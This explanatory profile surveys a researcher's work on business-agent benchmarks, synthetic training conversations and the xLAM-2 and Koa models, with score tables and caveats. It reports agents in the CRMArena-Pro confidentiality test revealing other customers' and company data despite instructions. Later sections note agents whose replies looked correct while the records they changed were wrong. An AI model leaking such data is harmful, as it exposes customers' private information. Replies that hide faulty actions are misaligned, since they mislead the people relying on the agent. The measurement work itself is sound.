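The team argued that CAT must have combined the skills, since it solved at least 5% of problems that neither adapter could solve alone. This assumes that each adapter still solved everything the base model could. Without that assumption, the two adapters might between them have solved up to 22.2% of the problems, more than CAT did, so the result makes real combination likely but does not prove it.

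The evidence from the other tests is weaker. On 200 biomedical reading questions, GPT-4, as judge, preferred CAT's answers overall, but CAT scored lowest of seven models for word overlap with the reference answers. The team considered that measure unsuitable because the reference answers were long. On 50 questions about a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual, CAT did better than mixed data, but systems that looked up the relevant passage did better still, so the oven manufacturer should probably try a search system over its manuals first.

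When the team combined three skills, training on mixed data beat every merging method. Each "skill" in that test was a different way of laying out the same word-counting question, so the result is weak evidence about larger numbers of skills, but it means that CAT's advantage is established only for pairs. With mixed data, however, adding a skill requires training again on the whole mixture.

### Two larger collaborations

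Prabhakar was the tenth author on *Language Models as Science Tutors*, a paper about language models as assistants for people studying science. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

She was the fifth of 11 authors on *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, a preprint from her time at Salesforce. It is about improving a model's reasoning through self-rewarding, in which the model supplies the reward signal for its own training.

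## What has she worked on at Salesforce, and how well do the agents perform?

Most of Prabhakar's work at Salesforce involves tool calls, which are structured requests by a model to run an outside function, such as `track_parcel(order="1042")`. She has helped to build tests of agents that work on business records and to train models to make better calls. In the tests she co-wrote in 2024 and 2025, even the best agents failed more than a third of the tasks. The best models now pass more than 80% of newer Salesforce tests, but the tasks are different, so comparing the figures does not measure progress.

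### CRMArena

Companies rarely publish their customer records, so researchers have little realistic data for testing agents. For *CRMArena*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) invented a shoe company and used GPT-4o to generate its records, which fill 16 linked tables, including customers, orders and support cases. Prabhakar was the second of nine authors.

The team also built hidden causes into the data. For example, each staff member's skill level determined whether they solved a case or passed it on. The team could use these hidden values to work out correct answers, but removed them before loading the records into a real Salesforce system, so the agent had only the data a company would have. Nine of the ten daily Salesforce users who tried the system rated it realistic or very realistic.

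The nine tasks come from the work of customer-service staff, analysts and managers. They include choosing who should handle a new case, finding a product's most common fault and spotting breaches of company policy. Each task has 130 queries. In five tasks, 30% of the queries have no answer, and the agent should reply "None" to these.

The team tested models in several set-ups. In one, ReAct, the agent wrote its own database queries. In another, it chose from 27 functions the team had written for these tasks.

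| Model | Average score with ReAct | Average score with prepared functions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 57.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.3% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 19.5% |

The functions helped the stronger models but hurt some of the others, which often called them incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned well but followed instructions poorly and was slow to change its approach after an error.

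### CRMArena-Pro

The follow-up, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), added sales work and price quotes. It simulates two companies, one selling to other businesses and one to consumers, with 83,670 records between them. It has 19 tasks, each with 100 queries per company. Prabhakar was again second of nine authors.

In one task, the agent must find which member of staff closes cases fastest, among those who handled more than one. Suppose Ana receives two new cases, closes one after three hours and passes the other to a colleague. Both cases count towards the two-case minimum, but only the first counts towards her average closing time, which is three hours. An agent without these rules will probably get the answer wrong.

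In the single-turn setting, the query includes the rules. In the multi-turn setting, a second language model plays the user and reveals information gradually, so the agent has to ask for what it needs.

| Model | Business company, single-turn | Business company, multi-turn | Consumer company, single-turn | Consumer company, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
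| o1 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 49.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 18.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 58% to 35%, compares a score for the consumer company with one for the business company. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 19 points for the consumer company and 28 points for the business company. The team read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine the model never obtained all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in only one. Models that asked more questions generally did better.

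Performance also varied by type of work. In single-turn tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% at assigning cases to the right person and 90% at assigning sales leads, but only about 35% on tasks that required it to search and interpret text.

These scores show little about whether an agent can safely change a record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) points out that both CRMArena benchmarks mainly check whether the agent finds the right answer. Even in the assignment tasks, the agent only names the right person and does not transfer the case. The models are also old now, though researchers still use the data. *CRMWeaver* (2025) builds a business agent and tests it on both benchmarks, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses 30 of the original questions.

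### Confidential data

CRMArena-Pro also tests whether agents refuse to reveal other customers' details, internal figures such as staff performance, and non-public company knowledge such as the rules for extra discounts. In one query, a customer who is not Jackson Kim asks about Jackson Kim's order, and the agent should refuse.

With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these queries. Huang and colleagues then explicitly told the agents to decline all three kinds of request. The table shows the single-turn results for the business company, along with scores on two ordinary customer-facing tasks.

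| Model | Refusals, before → after | Ordinary task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% → 62.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% → 37.5% | 18.1% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 34.2% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% → 24.2% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% → 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |

Even with direct instructions, the most cautious model failed to refuse in more than a third of cases. The instructions also worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused only 47.9% of the time. The team describes a trade-off between confidentiality and ordinary work, but its size varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ordinary work fell by almost six points, while GPT-4o mini's did not fall.

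GPT-4o judged the test and counted anything other than a clear refusal as a failure, so an agent that searched for Kim's order and found nothing would have failed without leaking any data. A company could also block a customer-facing agent from opening other customers' records, which would be safer than relying on instructions.

### APIGen-MT: making conversations to learn from

Training an agent to ask good questions requires examples of people and agents solving problems together, and few are public. In *APIGen-MT* (2025), joint first authors Prabhakar and Zuxin Liu and their colleagues generated these examples artificially. A single wrong step can ruin a conversation when a model writes it all in one go, so the team split the work into two stages.

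The first stage produces a blueprint, which contains the customer's request, the correct tool calls and the information the agent should give the customer. A language model proposes it from a set of tools, company policies, sample records and a description of the customer. Software runs the calls to make sure they work and checks them against the policies. Several language models then vote on whether the calls meet the request. If a blueprint fails, the model that proposed it receives the reasons and tries again. This feedback raised the share of successful blueprints from 28% to 70%.

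The team made harder tasks by joining several approved blueprints for the same customer. It then checked the combined tasks against the policies again, because actions that are acceptable separately can conflict, such as returning an order and cancelling it.

In the second stage, one model plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the agent. The customer model has the request but no information about the tools, and it gives out details a few at a time. Software compares the final state of the database and the agent's answers with the blueprint, and the team kept only the conversations that matched. For example, if a customer wants to return a lamp but keep the desk from the same order, and the agent returns both, the conversation is discarded.

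About 67% of the simulations succeeded, with an average of seven tool calls per conversation. Because the check covers only the result, a successful conversation can still include needless lookups. The team discarded the failed simulations but suggested that later work could use them to show a model what to avoid.

### How the xLAM-2 models scored

The team fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on these conversations and other agent data to make the xLAM-2 family. The models have from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

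The team tested them on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool calls more broadly. Narasimhan, Prabhakar's adviser at Princeton, co-wrote τ-bench.

| Model | τ-bench | BFCL, multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2, 70 billion | 56.2% | 75.1% |
| xLAM-2, 32 billion | 54.6% | 66.4% |
| xLAM-2, 8 billion | 46.7% | 69.3% |
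| xLAM-2, 1 billion | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 47.6% |
| o1 | 63.9% | 36.0% |

The largest model ranked first on BFCL in early April 2025, with 78.2% overall. Its lead came from the multi-turn tasks, and GPT-4o did better on some of the single-turn ones. On τ-bench, the 70-billion-parameter model scored well above the untuned Llama 3.1 70B (38.2%) but below o1 and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60.1%).

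The τ-bench scores need some caution because Prabhakar and colleagues built their blueprints from that benchmark's own tools and policies, so the models were trained in the same retail and airline settings used to test them. BFCL is better evidence that the training carries over to other tools. A model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on its multi-turn tasks, which is impressive.

### Koa: from agent specifications to practice conversations

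The xLAM-2 models learned by imitating successful conversations, while Koa learned by reinforcement learning, from scores on its own attempts. Koa is built on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, an open model from Nvidia. Salesforce announced Koa on 15 September 2026 as a model for its Agentforce software (Nordqvist, 2026, *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*).

Agentforce agents have specifications written in a language called Agent Script. A specification sets out which requests go to which part of the agent, which tools each part can use and what procedure it should follow. In the Koa paper, Chen and colleagues turned these specifications into training conversations:

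1. Software converts the specification into a map of the workflow, including the arguments that each tool needs and the records that it changes.
2. A simulation adds scenarios and customer personalities, such as an impatient customer with a late parcel.
3. Koa takes part in the conversation, starting either from the customer's first message or from partway through.
4. A smaller model, which does not change during training, plays the customer, imitates the tools where no real system exists, and judges the result.

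The judge has a numbered list of the customer's questions and decides whether Koa resolved each one:

reward = questions resolved ÷ all questions, or 0 if Koa makes the same tool call twice in a row

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, whether the address can still be changed and how long refunds usually take. If Koa resolves two of the three questions, the reward is 2/3, but it drops to 0 if Koa makes the same tool call twice in a row with the same arguments. A question that depends on customer data counts as resolved only if Koa got the data from a successful tool call, so a correct guess about where the parcel is doesn't count.

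Koa attempts each conversation several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. If three attempts earn 1, 2/3 and 0, the first two become more likely and the third less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the software discards them.

The team used only public and synthetic data, so Koa did not learn from real customers' conversations. But one small model simulated the customer and the tools and also served as the judge, so its mistakes could affect the whole simulation. A separate training environment avoids this problem by giving a reward of 1 only when Koa's actions produce the correct final records.

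### How good is Koa?

The main test, CRMAgentBench, has 97 multi-turn tasks for five kinds of business agent. A task counts as solved only if every check passes, including checks on the records the agent changed.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% |
| Koa | 87% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% |
| Koa's base model | 79% |

Koa leads its base by about seven tasks and GPT-4.1 by about four. Differences this small could partly be luck. Koa also improved unevenly, going from 74% to 91% on field-service tasks but staying at 77% on customer service, where GPT-5.5 scored 92%.

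Chen and colleagues found that training on Salesforce's own specifications brought a small benefit in their tests. They first trained the model on public and synthetic material from several fields, then on the Salesforce specifications. On a set of tool calls labelled by people, the second stage raised the share with the right tool and arguments from 0.825 to 0.842. On a synthetic set, the share was 0.845 both before and after.

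The training also made Koa worse at recognising when none of its tools fits a request. Its score on the part of BFCL that tests this was 63.79%, down from 71.67% for its base model, and almost all of the fall came in the second stage of training. Koa got better at recognising when a tool was relevant, so it seems to have become more likely to call tools in general. The reward may have encouraged this, since it gives credit for answers from successful calls and does not penalise an unnecessary call unless it repeats the last one.

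Salesforce built both Koa and the main tests on which it did well. On public tests, Koa's gains over its base model nearly disappear. It scored 69.3% on Tau2Bench, a successor to τ-bench, compared with 68.6% for the base model and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and its overall BFCL score was slightly lower than the base model's. The team presents these results as evidence that Koa kept its general abilities, which is fair apart from the problem with unsuitable tools.

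CRM-Agent-Bench, a larger Salesforce test with 555 tasks, came out two weeks after the Koa paper. Its tasks come partly from five CRM applications that match the five agents in the Koa test. Koa's base model solved 65.6%, GPT-5.5 solved 81.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 83.6%. Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 systems but not Koa itself. Two of the three authors also worked on Koa, so a Koa score would not have been independent.

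Inspecting the records revealed errors that the agents' replies did not show. In one conversation, an agent gave a correct reply about a $15.50 purchase but had processed it twice, leaving the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems the researchers examined, judging only the replies would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. The agents were also unreliable across repeated runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three runs but solved only 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

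### Other Salesforce papers

Prabhakar's other papers at Salesforce are on similar topics, except for the self-rewarding reasoning preprint. The years below are publication years, or preprint years for papers with no published version.

| Work | Year | Purpose | Her place in the author list |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 2025 | Open models for tool calls and other agent tasks | 9th |
| ActionStudio | 2025 | Software for preparing data and training such models | 7th |
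| ToolScan | 2025 | Benchmark that classifies errors in tool calls | 5th |
| UserBench | 2025 | Tests agents with users who reveal their wishes gradually | Middle |
| UserRL | 2025 | Reinforcement learning for agents that work with users | 3rd |
| xRouter | 2025 | Trains a model to choose between other models, taking cost into account | Middle |
| Enterprise Deep Research | 2025 | Several agents that research business questions under a person's guidance | 1st |
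| Grounded Test-Time Adaptation | 2025 | Helps agents adjust to unfamiliar systems while in use | Middle |
| LoCoBench-Agent | 2025 | Tests agents on software projects with a lot of code | 12th |
| Critical-State RL | 2026 | Finds which step of a conversation is worth training | 4th |

Prabhakar gives her place on xLAM on her website, but the Koa paper's reference list leaves her out of that paper's authors.

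*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in rewards like Koa's, which score a whole conversation without showing which step made the difference. The method holds one response fixed and replays what follows several times, which separates the response's effect from later luck. The researchers tested it on BFCL tasks in which a necessary tool is missing at first. For one of Google's Gemma models, the method picked out the response just after the tool became available. Training that response alone raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training the response before it lowered accuracy to 9.5%.
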